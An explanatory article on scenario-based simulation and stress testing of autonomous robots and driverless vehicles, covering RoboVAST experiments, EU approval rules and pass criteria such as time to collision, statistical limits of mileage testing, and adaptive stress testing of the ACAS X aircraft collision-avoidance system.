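# Scenario-Based Simulation and Stress Testing of Autonomous Robots, and Its Independent Oversight

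## What is scenario-based simulation testing, and why use it?

Scenario-based simulation testing tests an autonomous robot before people rely on it. Engineers run the robot's software in a computer model of the world, stage a situation such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb, and check how the robot responds. Developers of driverless cars, warehouse machines and drones use it because they can repeat rare or dangerous situations as often as they like without hurting anyone. They also test real machines on closed tracks and in ordinary use. United Nations rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, as UN News (2026) reported in June.

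### One test from start to finish

In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) tested the navigation software of the TurtleBot 4, a small, wheeled indoor research robot, at speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second. RoboVAST is their open-source tool for generating and running such tests in bulk.

The test begins with a map of a building. The tool picks a start point and a goal that the robot can reach, and a simulator builds the rooms and puts a virtual robot at the start. The navigation software runs much as it would on the real machine, but it gets its laser-scanner readings from the simulator and sends its wheel commands back to it. During the run, a box half a metre wide appears on the robot's path, one or two metres ahead. The software has to detect the box and stop or steer round it. The tool records where the robot goes and what its software does until the robot reaches the goal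 or time runs out.

A pass rule determines from the recording whether the robot passed the test. Pasch and colleagues based theirs on braking distance. At 0.5 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.5² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.05 metres to stop. They added this distance to the robot's radius (0.15 metres) and the distance from the centre of the box to its corner, and they failed every run in which the robot's centre came closer than this total to the centre of the box. The rule is strict because it treats a square box as the circle through its corners, so a robot that passes the flat side with a gap of less than about 15 centimetres fails even if it touches nothing. It is also lenient because the stopping distance leaves no allowance for the time the software takes to react.

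Sensor noise and small timing differences can make one run differ from the next, so Pasch and colleagues ran each version of the test 20 times. Their safety tests also included versions with static clutter and with degraded sensors. Across the whole set, the robot failed 10,065 of 25,966 runs, and about 94% of those failures came from versions it failed all 20 times. These failures are easier to diagnose because an engineer can reproduce them at will. Not all the failures were necessarily collisions, because a run can fail the pass rule without one.

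### Scenarios, from words to numbers

The *system under test* is whatever the test examines, which may be the whole robot or only part of its software, such as the path planner. A *scenario* describes a situation over time, covering the place, the conditions, the other actors and what they do.

Engineers write scenarios at different levels of detail. Zhang, in *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a report from the University of Warwick, credits the usual division into three levels to a 2018 paper by Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer. A *functional* scenario is in words: a car drives along a street, and a pedestrian in plain view crosses in front of it. A *logical* scenario puts ranges in place of the words: the car travels at any speed up to 60 km/h and the pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h. A *concrete* scenario has one fixed value for everything, say 50 km/h and 4 km/h on a dry road at noon,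 with the pedestrian stepping out 40 metres ahead. Only a concrete scenario can actually run. (Some writers add a fourth, "abstract" level between functional and logical, for descriptions that a machine can read but that have no ranges yet.)

The two speed ranges in this example come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for approving the automated driving systems of driverless vehicles. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driving. The pass rule is simple, since the ADS has to avoid the collision within those ranges. It is harder to decide which tests to run and when they have covered enough, because even this one logical scenario contains an unlimited number of concrete ones.

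The developer also has to state the robot's *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, including places, speeds, weather, light, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic. The ODD of a shuttle bus might be a single business park, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h and never in snow. Testers draw their scenarios from the ODD and include its edges, because the shuttle also has to respond safely when it starts to snow.

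The European Commission sorts scenarios within the ODD by what they require of the vehicle. *Nominal* scenarios are ordinary operation, such as following a car that slows down gently. *Critical* scenarios need prompt action to avoid harm. Their causes include bad driving by others, heavy rain, glare from low sun in the cameras, and miscommunication. In *failure* scenarios, part of the vehicle has broken down. Whether this creates an emergency depends on how much safety remains without that part. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change these definitions.

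The Commission counts *edge cases* among the critical scenarios and describes them as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. Engineers often use the term more broadly, for any rare situation at or near the limits of what the robot can handle. This includes unusual combinations of ordinary things, such as low sun, a wet road and a cyclist carrying a ladder, which a developer may never have tested together.

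A *stress test* is a test, or an automated search over many tests, designed to make the robot fail. Pasch and colleagues fixed their settings in advance and ran every planned combination. In a search, an algorithm instead uses the results so far to choose the next settings. Zhang describes a search in which the algorithm keeps proposing new speeds or accelerations to try to violate the pass rule.

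### How much of the test is real

Simulations differ in whether the simulated world responds to the robot. In an *open-loop* simulation it does not. An engineer might play a recorded street scene to a car's software and count the pedestrians it fails to detect. If the software commands the car to brake, the recording continues as if the car had not braked. This is good enough for testing perception, but it cannot show whether the car would have avoided the pedestrian. In a *closed-loop* simulation the robot's actions change what happens next. In the TurtleBot test, for example, every wheel command moves the virtual robot, and the next laser reading comes from its new position. More elaborate closed-loop simulations include other actors that react, such as a following driver who brakes when the car in front does. The result then depends on how the simulation models drivers' behavior.

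Test set-ups also differ in how much of the actual robot they include. In *software-in-the-loop* testing, engineers run the robot's code on general-purpose computers and simulate everything else. The main advantage is that they can run many copies at once. Pasch and colleagues simulated about 1,800 hours of robot operation in roughly seven hours on a cloud cluster with up to 1,920 processors.

*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing runs the robot's final software on its final electronics. A simulator supplies the signals that would normally come from the sensors and receives the commands that would normally go to the motors or brakes. This can expose faults that don't appear on an office computer, such as a processor that is too slow for its job. However, it loses most of the speed advantage of software-only simulation, because the electronics run in real time.

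In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, engineers put a real vehicle on a test track or test bed and add virtual surroundings. For example, the car uses its real brakes and tyres to slow down for a simulated pedestrian.

A sensible test programme mixes these. Zhang describes using simulation to pick a few interesting scenarios from a very large set, then repeating those in the real world, where tests are expensive, risky and slow (a tester may have to wait weeks for fog). This assumes that the simulator resembles reality closely enough for the purpose, which the developer has to show separately.

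### Why not just drive for long enough?

A more obvious way to show that a robot is safe would be to let it work for a long time and count the accidents. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long that would take for driverless cars. Their calculation became a standard argument for testing in other ways.

Let *p* be the probability of a death in any one mile. Suppose that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent of each other. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a clean record so long that a car with a death rate of *p* would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

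(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is very small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*n* = ln(1/0.05) / *p* ≈ 3.0 / *p*

In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Putting *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

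Those miles would support only the claim that the cars are no deadlier than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years of driving, to show that the cars are 20% better with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. The test would also be dangerous, because cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would kill an average of three people over 275 million miles.

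Part of this argument is dated. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 test cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. At the same pace as the 100 cars, 2,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But a company with 2,000 driverless cars on public roads has in effect already released them, and the argument is about what anyone can know before release. The argument is also much weaker for less serious harm. Crashes of all kinds are common enough that 1.6 million crash-free miles, a month's driving for the 100 cars, would show a reported-crash rate no worse than that of human drivers.

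The formula also works per hour, which suits robots that do not cover much distance. The European Commission's indicative target for new driverless vehicles is one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing through operation alone that vehicles meet this target would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years with 100 vehicles running nonstop.

Software updates are a further problem. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that new software can break this assumption. In principle, every change resets the count to zero, because the earlier miles were driven with the old software. A developer may be able to argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but the miles alone are not enough to show that.

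Test miles also need to be driven in the conditions the system is designed for. Zhang imagines a motorway driving system that completes 11 billion miles on minor roads in a desert. Those miles would not support a claim that the system is safe on motorways.

With designed scenarios, testers don't have to wait for rare events to occur on the road. A tester who wants to know how a car handles a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van can stage that event thousands of times in an afternoon, and repeat the tests after the next update. But the results don't show how often the car would fail in ordinary driving. Ordinary driving samples situations roughly as often as they occur, as Zhao and colleagues explain, whereas designed scenarios are deliberately chosen to be hard. Ten failures in a thousand staged tests therefore do not mean that the car will fail in 1% of its encounters on the road. Estimating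 that rate also requires information about how often each situation arises. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in all circumstances. Scenario testing is useful before release mainly because it finds faults early and cheaply, but it does not by itself produce the death rate that the mileage calculation was meant to estimate.

### Who tests, and who has to be convinced

The *developer* (in vehicle law, the manufacturer) builds the robot, chooses most of the scenarios and runs most of the tests. An *approval authority* is the public body that approves a type of vehicle, and a *technical service* is an organisation that carries out assessments and tests on the authority's behalf. Under the European Commission's rules, the authority or the technical service spot-checks the manufacturer's claims and must conduct or witness some tests, because approval may not rest on computer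 simulation alone. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

A developer tries to convince an assessor mainly through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Simulation results support particular claims in the safety case, for example that the car will stop for a pedestrian in plain view from any speed up to 60 km/h.

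## How is a test scenario built, and what counts as passing?

A manufacturer that claims its vehicle is safe throughout its ODD has to explain how it chose the situations it tested. The European Commission requires a minimum set of scenarios for driverless vehicles, including changing lanes, turning across traffic, emergency braking, joining and leaving a motorway, passing a toll station and parking. Only the scenarios relevant to the vehicle's ODD apply. The manufacturer also has to generate its own scenarios for critical situations that are reasonably foreseeable in the ODD, and document its method.

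### From a list of conditions to a list of tests

The Commission sets out the principles of that method in an appendix. They are easiest to follow with an example, such as the shuttle bus in its business park.

The engineers first list what the ODD contains. The Commission's headings are scenery (the roads, the kerbs, the gate), environmental conditions (daylight, rain), dynamic elements (other traffic and pedestrians) and operational constraints (the 30 km/h limit).

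Next they pair each object with the things it might do. The Commission's sample table has ten events for vehicles alone, including braking ahead of the shuttle, cutting in, and drifting over from the oncoming lane. Pedestrians may cross at or away from a crossing, or walk along the pavement. The table also lists animals, debris and stray shopping carts.

Each event then gets a required response. If a pedestrian crosses the road away from a crossing, the shuttle should yield, slow down and stop. If an oncoming vehicle drifts into the shuttle's lane, the shuttle may slow down, stop, move over within the lane or leave the lane. These responses give the engineers a list of skills the shuttle needs and a first draft of the pass rules. The Commission's sample has no responses for animals or debris, so the manufacturer has to work those out itself.

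At this point the engineers have nominal scenarios without numbers. To get critical scenarios, they make the conditions more extreme and combine them. The pedestrian now runs out from behind a parked van in heavy rain, with a car close behind the shuttle. For failure scenarios they add a fault, so the shuttle's front laser scanner fails just as the pedestrian appears.

Last, the engineers choose the values, and the manufacturer has to support them with evidence such as its own recordings, accident data and studies of how people drive. The Commission adds that the values for critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already in a database. If the fastest pedestrian in the manufacturer's recordings ran at 12 km/h, that alone does not make 12 km/h the upper limit.

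Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, a guidance document from the European Commission's research centre, treat "reasonably foreseeable" as a matter of degree. Their examples range from ordinary braking by the car in front to a car that suddenly cuts in and brakes fully on a clear, fast road, which they consider extremely unlikely. They advise manufacturers to include even implausible scenarios in the risk analysis and label them as implausible, so that none is left out by oversight.

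However, their guidance gives no method for turning the generated scenarios into a finite catalogue of concrete tests. Two manufacturers could follow every step for the same business park and end up with quite different catalogues. ISO 34505, an international standard on evaluating scenarios and generating test cases, has since been published, and is listed in Britain as BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025).

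### What experts foresee and what recordings contain

The Commission accepts scenarios drawn from expert knowledge and from data. A common expert method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst takes a command, such as "brake", and asks what happens if the system doesn't send it, sends it needlessly, sends it too late or cancels it too soon. The analyst then looks for circumstances that could cause each of these failures. For example, the shuttle might release its brakes too soon because a lamp post hides the pedestrian for half a second.

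This can uncover dangers that have never hurt anyone, but it depends on what the analysts think of and doesn't show how often a situation arises. It also produces many scenarios, and Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that only a small share of them are edge cases. The survey *Safety Concerns in Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that scenarios built from expert rules are easy to interpret and repeat, but poor at capturing rare interactions that emerge among several road users.

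The events in recorded traffic and crash reports really happened, and with enough recordings an engineer can estimate how often such events occur. But dangerous events are scarce even in very large collections. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) used data from an American project that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. A search for dangerous cut-ins, in which another car moves abruptly into the lane just ahead, found 685 events, including three crashes. Checking a sample of these for video quality, real danger and type of reaction left 38 events.

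Recordings also miss some events because of how people collect them. The American project found its dangerous events mainly by looking for hard braking and swerving, so it would usually miss cases where a driver never noticed the danger and didn't crash.

The two sources, experts and recordings, work better together. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers compare each recorded event with their list of objects, conditions and values. They add anything missing from the list and widen a range when a recorded value falls outside it. Then they recombine the objects, conditions and values to produce situations that the experts had not encountered and the cameras had not recorded.

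### Turning a description into something a simulator can run

A simulator needs its instructions in a formal language. OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the industry association ASAM, describes the actors, their manoeuvres and the triggers. An engineer can specify that a pedestrian starts walking at 4 km/h when the car is 40 metres away. The road layout goes in a separate file in a companion format, OpenDRIVE. Scenic, a language from academic research, describes scenes probabilistically. The user writes that a pedestrian stands somewhere behind a van, between 20 and 50 metres ahead, and the software samples as many concrete scenes as needed.

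RoboVAST shows how to produce such scenarios in bulk. The TurtleBot test with the box came from a campaign of 5,480 variants, which Pasch and colleagues generated by varying three dimensions:

- **The robot.** They changed the size that the navigation software assumes the robot to be, the share of laser data lost (from none to 15%) and the amount of noise in the rest.
- **The environment.** They used five maps, one of them based on a real university building of 7,000 square metres, and put different numbers of obstacles in them.
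- **The task.** They varied the start, the goals and the length of the route, and sometimes made the robot go round twice.

Combining all the values without restrictions would create impossible tests, such as a goal behind a solid wall. RoboVAST therefore lets users set constraints, and it builds each scenario in a fixed order because each step depends on the one before. One small program makes the floor plan, the next finds a route that the robot can travel on it, and a third places obstacles along that route. In Pasch and colleagues' example, a 15-metre route with a density of 0.4 boxes per metre gets six boxes.

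Each program applies all of its settings to every partial scenario it receives, so three floor plans, ten routes and four obstacle settings would give 120 variants. Sometimes the boxes don't fit, and RoboVAST then records that it could not build the scenario, but does not count this as a failure by the robot. The user fixes the starting values of the random number generators, so anyone with the same inputs can rebuild exactly the same tests.

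RoboVAST writes the final values into an OpenSCENARIO description. Another tool turns the description into a *behaviour tree*, a kind of flow chart with instructions to wait until the simulator and the robot are ready, send the goal, record the run and stop it when time is up.

All this makes the choice of tests explicit and repeatable, which improves on an engineer picking a few by hand, but the choice can still be wrong. Somebody chose the figure of 15% data loss, for example, and the tool cannot show whether real scanners lose 2% or 40%. The simulated worlds are also quite simple, with no people walking about, and Pasch and colleagues tested only one robot with one navigation package.

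### Asking language models for edge cases

Hodge and colleagues used language models to generate difficult layouts. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit up to 20 numbered tiles in order in a round room while avoiding obstacles. It had learned to navigate by trial and error over 15 million practice scenarios.

Two language models ran on a laptop. Qwen3-Coder received descriptions of the room, the robot, the safety requirements and the task, and drafted layouts in batches of four. Nemotron 3 criticised each draft, and Qwen revised it. Hodge and colleagues used a separate model for criticism because they had found that Qwen accepted its own drafts too readily. Ordinary software checked the format and sent the layout to the simulator, where the robot attempted the task 50 times.

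The results determined the next request, making the loop a simple automated search for failures. If the robot succeeded in 45 attempts or fewer, collided more than 24 times, or reached less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the software asked Qwen for similar layouts. Otherwise, it showed Qwen short descriptions of recent layouts and asked for something different.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of the language models' layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, with 50 attempts per layout. The robot completed fewer of the language models' layouts, had more collisions in them and took longer paths. The worst ones had dense clusters of obstacles around the starting point, which gives an engineer something specific to fix.

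The comparison isn't quite fair, however. The models' layouts generally had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed, while the random layouts had one to 20 tiles and either one to ten or five to ten obstacles. Some of the extra difficulty must come from the larger numbers, and a random set with ten obstacles and 20 tiles in every layout would have shown how much. The models also sometimes placed more than ten obstacles, so a few failures may have occurred in rooms the robot wasn't meant to handle.

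Hodge and colleagues judged the results mostly by the simulator's own measurements, but they also watched some of the runs and read the models' descriptions of the layouts. They were puzzled that the robot's typical score was higher in the language models' layouts than in the random ones, even though it failed more of the models' layouts. They suspect that some revisions made a hard layout easy. They also found that the models covered the room less evenly than random generation did, because the models tended to put obstacles in neat patterns such as lines, arcs and diamonds. They sensibly recommend the method as a supplement to random generation.

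### Deciding what counts as a pass

The most obvious pass rule is to fail every run with a collision, but not all tests use it. Hodge and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the robot reached its last tile, even if it had hit something on the way. In one layout, the robot had 144 collisions in 50 attempts, and 43 of those attempts counted as successes. The researchers reported collisions separately, but a reader who saw only the success rate would think the robot had done well.

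Under a collision rule, a car that misses a cyclist by two centimetres also passes, so testers often require a margin, like the stopping distance in the TurtleBot safety tests. The size of the margin can decide the result. In another part of their campaign, Pasch and colleagues measured how far the robot strayed from the ideal path and set the limit by multiplying the length of the path by the robot's assumed radius. For a 20-metre path and a radius of 0.22 metres, the limit is 4.4 metres, wider than most corridors. The robot passed 98% of these runs, but that reflects the loose limit more than the robot's performance.

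*Time to collision* (TTC) expresses the margin in seconds. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a TTC of three seconds. A tester can record the lowest value in a run and fail the run if it drops below a threshold. TTC doesn't account for braking or acceleration, and it misses some obvious dangers, such as two cars travelling one metre apart at the same speed, which have an infinite TTC. Researchers have proposed many alternatives. *Acceleration Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment* describes one that gave fewer false alarms and missed fewer dangers than TTC when its developers applied it to recorded traffic.

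#### The European rule for cut-ins

The European Commission uses TTC to decide which cut-ins a driverless vehicle has to survive. Suppose the vehicle is going faster than the car that cuts in, by a speed difference *v*. It needs a time *ρ* to start emergency braking and a further time *τ* to build up to its full deceleration *β*. Until the speeds match, it closes the gap by approximately

*vρ* + *vτ*/2 + *v*²/(2*β*)

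Dividing by *v* turns this distance into a TTC:

TTC = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

The vehicle has to avoid a collision whenever the TTC is above this value at the moment the other car is 30 centimetres into its lane. The Commission sets *ρ* at 0.1 seconds, *τ* at 0.3 seconds and *β* at 6 metres per second squared. For a vehicle doing 100 km/h and a car that cuts in at 50 km/h, *v* is 13.9 metres per second, and

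TTC = 13.9/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 ≈ 1.41 seconds

This is a gap of about 19.5 metres. If the car cuts in 25 metres ahead, the vehicle has to avoid hitting it. If the car cuts in 15 metres ahead, a collision does not break the rule. Even then, the vehicle may switch from trying to avoid the crash to making it less severe only if the manufacturer can show that this is safer.

The Commission assumes much gentler braking, 2.4 metres per second squared, when a bus with standing or unbelted passengers meets a vehicle that cuts in, and it sets *τ* at 0.12 seconds. The bus then needs more room, so the rule excuses more collisions:

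| Speed difference | Belted passengers | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s (1.3 m) | 0.74 s (2.1 m) |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.90 s (15.8 m) |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s (19.5 m) | 3.05 s (42.4 m) |

For pedestrians and cyclists, the Commission returns to 6 metres per second squared even when passengers are standing. In effect, it accepts that passengers may fall if that saves someone outside the vehicle.

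The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Apart from that condition, the Commission requires the same result in all environmental conditions. This is harder to achieve on snow, because braking at 6 metres per second squared takes a friction coefficient of about 0.6 and a snowy road provides much less. A vehicle that works in snow would have to compensate for weaker braking, perhaps by slowing down as soon as the neighbouring car starts to drift.

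If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle has to cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, so a run can pass even if the car hits the pedestrian. For automated parking, the European Commission dropped the thresholds in its 2026 amendment. At speeds up to 30 km/h, the vehicle has to avoid colliding with anything in its path, and the approval authority sets the detailed pass and fail criteria.

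#### Obeying the rules of the road

A vehicle can also fail by forcing others to react, even if it never comes near a collision. When a driverless vehicle turns across traffic, cars with priority should not have to slow down. If heavy traffic makes this impractical, the Commission still sets a minimum time to collision (TTC) for those cars, assuming that their drivers take 1.5 seconds to react and brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared.

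Engineers have to remove every ambiguity from such rules before a program can check them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Mansion and colleagues, 2024) uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. It can express, for example, that whenever another car enters the lane, the gap has to return to a safe distance within a set number of seconds. A program can then check the recording of each run against the formula. The paper's formulas include a published definition of a safe following distance, but for many rules of the road, someone would first have to decide how many seconds a phrase like "without undue delay" allows.

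#### Doing as well as a good driver

Some crashes are unavoidable, so a useful rule cannot fail a vehicle for every crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) explains that the regulation uses a simulation of a skilled and attentive human driver in the same situation to determine which collisions are preventable.

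The simulated driver is a set of equations, and it matters a great deal whether it behaves like a good driver. Olleja and colleagues tested the regulation's two driver models on their 38 recorded near-crashes. They reconstructed each event, removed the real driver's reaction so that the car kept a constant speed, and then let each model control the braking. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

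The first model, the "competent and careful" driver, detects a cut-in once the other car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes hard only if the time to collision is below two seconds. The model braked in 34 events, and in 27 of them it braked later than the real driver. Its median delay relative to the real driver across all 34 was half a second. It also crashed in three events in which the real drivers had avoided a crash. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the model's reaction time does not shorten when the danger is sudden.

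The second model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the threat. It did not crash, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. It once reacted to a car two lanes away.

If the simulated driver reacts too slowly, a crash that most people would have avoided counts as unpreventable, and a poor system can pass. If it brakes too readily, the test may require more than any human could do. The second error is safer for the public, though a manufacturer might reasonably object to it.

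Thirty-eight events are not many, and they include only cut-ins in which the driver braked rather than swerved. The real drivers' perfect record also partly reflects the selection, because a near-crash is by definition not a crash. But this probably matters little, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were average at best. A model of a careful driver should have done better than them, so the first model's late braking is hard to defend.

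The European cut-in rule does not use a human benchmark in this way. It allows 0.1 seconds before braking starts, where the "competent and careful" model takes 1.15. (The two clocks start at different moments, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

Some situations can't be judged by a simple rule. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, a car might wait, edge past or turn round, and any of these could be right. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest assessing such cases separately, by judging the vehicle's behaviour as a whole instead of giving a pass or a fail.

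### Why one run is not enough

Even with a perfect pass rule, a single run can mislead. Pasch and colleagues, who ran every variant 20 times, divided the variants into three sets with different aims and pass rules:

| Set | Variants | Runs passed | Failures from variants that failed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (obstacles) | 1,872 | 61% | 94% |
| Robustness (poor sensor data) | 1,792 | 83% | 33% |
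| Performance (following the path) | 1,816 | 98% | 35% |

In the safety set, all 20 runs of a variant usually had the same result. Results varied more in the robustness set, where two thirds of the failures came from variants that the robot sometimes passed. This makes sense because lost and noisy laser data affect the robot differently each time. An engineer who ran each of these variants only once would have missed many weaknesses and dismissed others as bad luck.

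Twenty repetitions of 5,480 variants make 109,600 runs, but the published passes and failures add up to only 89,739. The missing 19,861 are presumably start-up failures, in which the robot crashed or stopped before it moved. Pasch and colleagues excluded these because they do not come from the navigation software. That is reasonable for their purpose, although start-up failures may still matter to a robot's owner.

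Twenty runs are enough to tell a variant that nearly always fails from one that nearly always passes. They are not enough to show that a variant is safe. The formula for crash-free miles also works for independent runs. After 20 clean ones, at 95% confidence, the highest failure rate *p* that is still possible follows from:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A robot that passes all 20 runs may still fail about one time in seven. A robot that fails 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing a single run and a 36% chance of passing all 20.

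For a single variant, it takes 299 runs without a failure to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%. The runs also have to differ in the ways that real runs differ. If the simulator and the robot's software are both fully deterministic, every repetition is a copy of the first run and adds no evidence.

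## How do stress tests search for failures?

A tester who picks scenarios at random spends most of the computing time on ones that end safely. For example, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) quotes results for a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In nearly six million simulated encounters, only about one in 5,700 led to a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

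A search uses earlier results to choose the next test, which only helps if tests similar to a failing one are also likely to fail. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) explains that adaptive random testing, for example, assumes that failing tests form connected regions. If a car stops 20 centimetres short of a pedestrian at 48 km/h, then 50 km/h is a better next test than 20 km/h. Most searches need a score, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian during the run, because a pass alone doesn't show how close the robot came to failing.

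### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and others introduced *adaptive stress testing* (AST) in 2015. It searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure, while many other methods search for any failure.

AST treats a simulation as a series of decisions. At each time step, an algorithm picks a *disturbance*, which can be anything random in the robot's surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next move. The robot's software responds as usual, and the simulation moves on. A model based on data or expert judgement gives the probability *p*(*x* | *s*) of each disturbance *x* in the current situation *s*. Among all the runs that end in a failure, the algorithm looks for the one with the highest total of

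log *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) + log *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the algorithm can add to its score at each step.

Suppose that a car approaches a pedestrian and that two sequences of four steps end in a crash:

| Step | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian waits (0.9) | Pedestrian starts to cross at walking pace (0.05) |
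| 2 | Pedestrian waits (0.9) | Camera misses the pedestrian (0.1) |
| 3 | Pedestrian waits (0.9) | Camera misses the pedestrian again (0.1) |
| 4 | Pedestrian leaps in front of the car (0.00001) | Camera detects the pedestrian too late (0.9) |
| Probability of the path | 0.0000073 | 0.00045 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | −11.8 | −7.7 |

Path B is about 62 times as probable, so AST returns path B. That path is also more useful to find, because an engineer can improve the camera software but can't do much about the leap.

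The algorithm finds such paths by *reinforcement learning*, learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It receives the log-probability of each disturbance as a reward, plus a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure. If the run ends without one, it receives a penalty proportional to the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing. This penalty guides the search before it has found any failure.

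The bonus for failure has to be large. In the example, a run in which the pedestrian waits all four times has a log-probability of −0.4. If the car passes three metres away and the penalty is one point per metre, the run scores −3.4. Without a bonus, path B scores only −7.7, so the search would settle on the run with no failure. A bonus of 100 raises path B's score to 92.3 and path A's to 88.2.

AST needs very little information about the robot. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see. Their algorithm therefore controlled only the *seeds*, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) notes that this avoids having to control every part of a complicated simulator, including its sensor, aircraft and pilot models. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the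 algorithm can return to an earlier point in a simulation by replaying them. It keeps a tree of the seeds it has tried and follows the branches that have scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. When it finds a failure, it returns a list of seeds that reproduces it.

#### What it found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They started from 100 encounters between two aircraft and gave the algorithm 2,000 attempts at each. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

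In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond. An instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft towards the other one. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and considered it important enough to work on, though it was rare. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to the existing system, TCAS, in September 2018.

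Some of the other failures were less useful. In one group, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived at another just as they were about to pass, too late for any system to help. AST favours probable failures but returns an implausible one if it can find nothing else. The ranking also depends on the probability model. The simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues judged these manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted.

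They also developed a version of AST that partly solves this problem. It runs two simulators with the same seeds, one for each system, and looks for cases where only one system fails. Such a failure was clearly avoidable, because the other system avoided it. The method searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths for each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near mid-air collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they swapped the two systems, 39 paths led to one under TCAS but not under ACAS X. The comparison also showed a trade-off: ACAS X warns pilots later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

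#### From aircraft to ships

Researchers have since applied AST to other systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found more failures with AST, and more probable ones, than with the methods they compared it to.

In a more recent version for ships, described in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an algorithm to steer two ships towards a third that had automatic collision avoidance. The algorithm could change the course of each of the two ships up to five times, by no more than 30 degrees at a time. After training, it caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had practised on. A training run took about five days on 64 processor cores.

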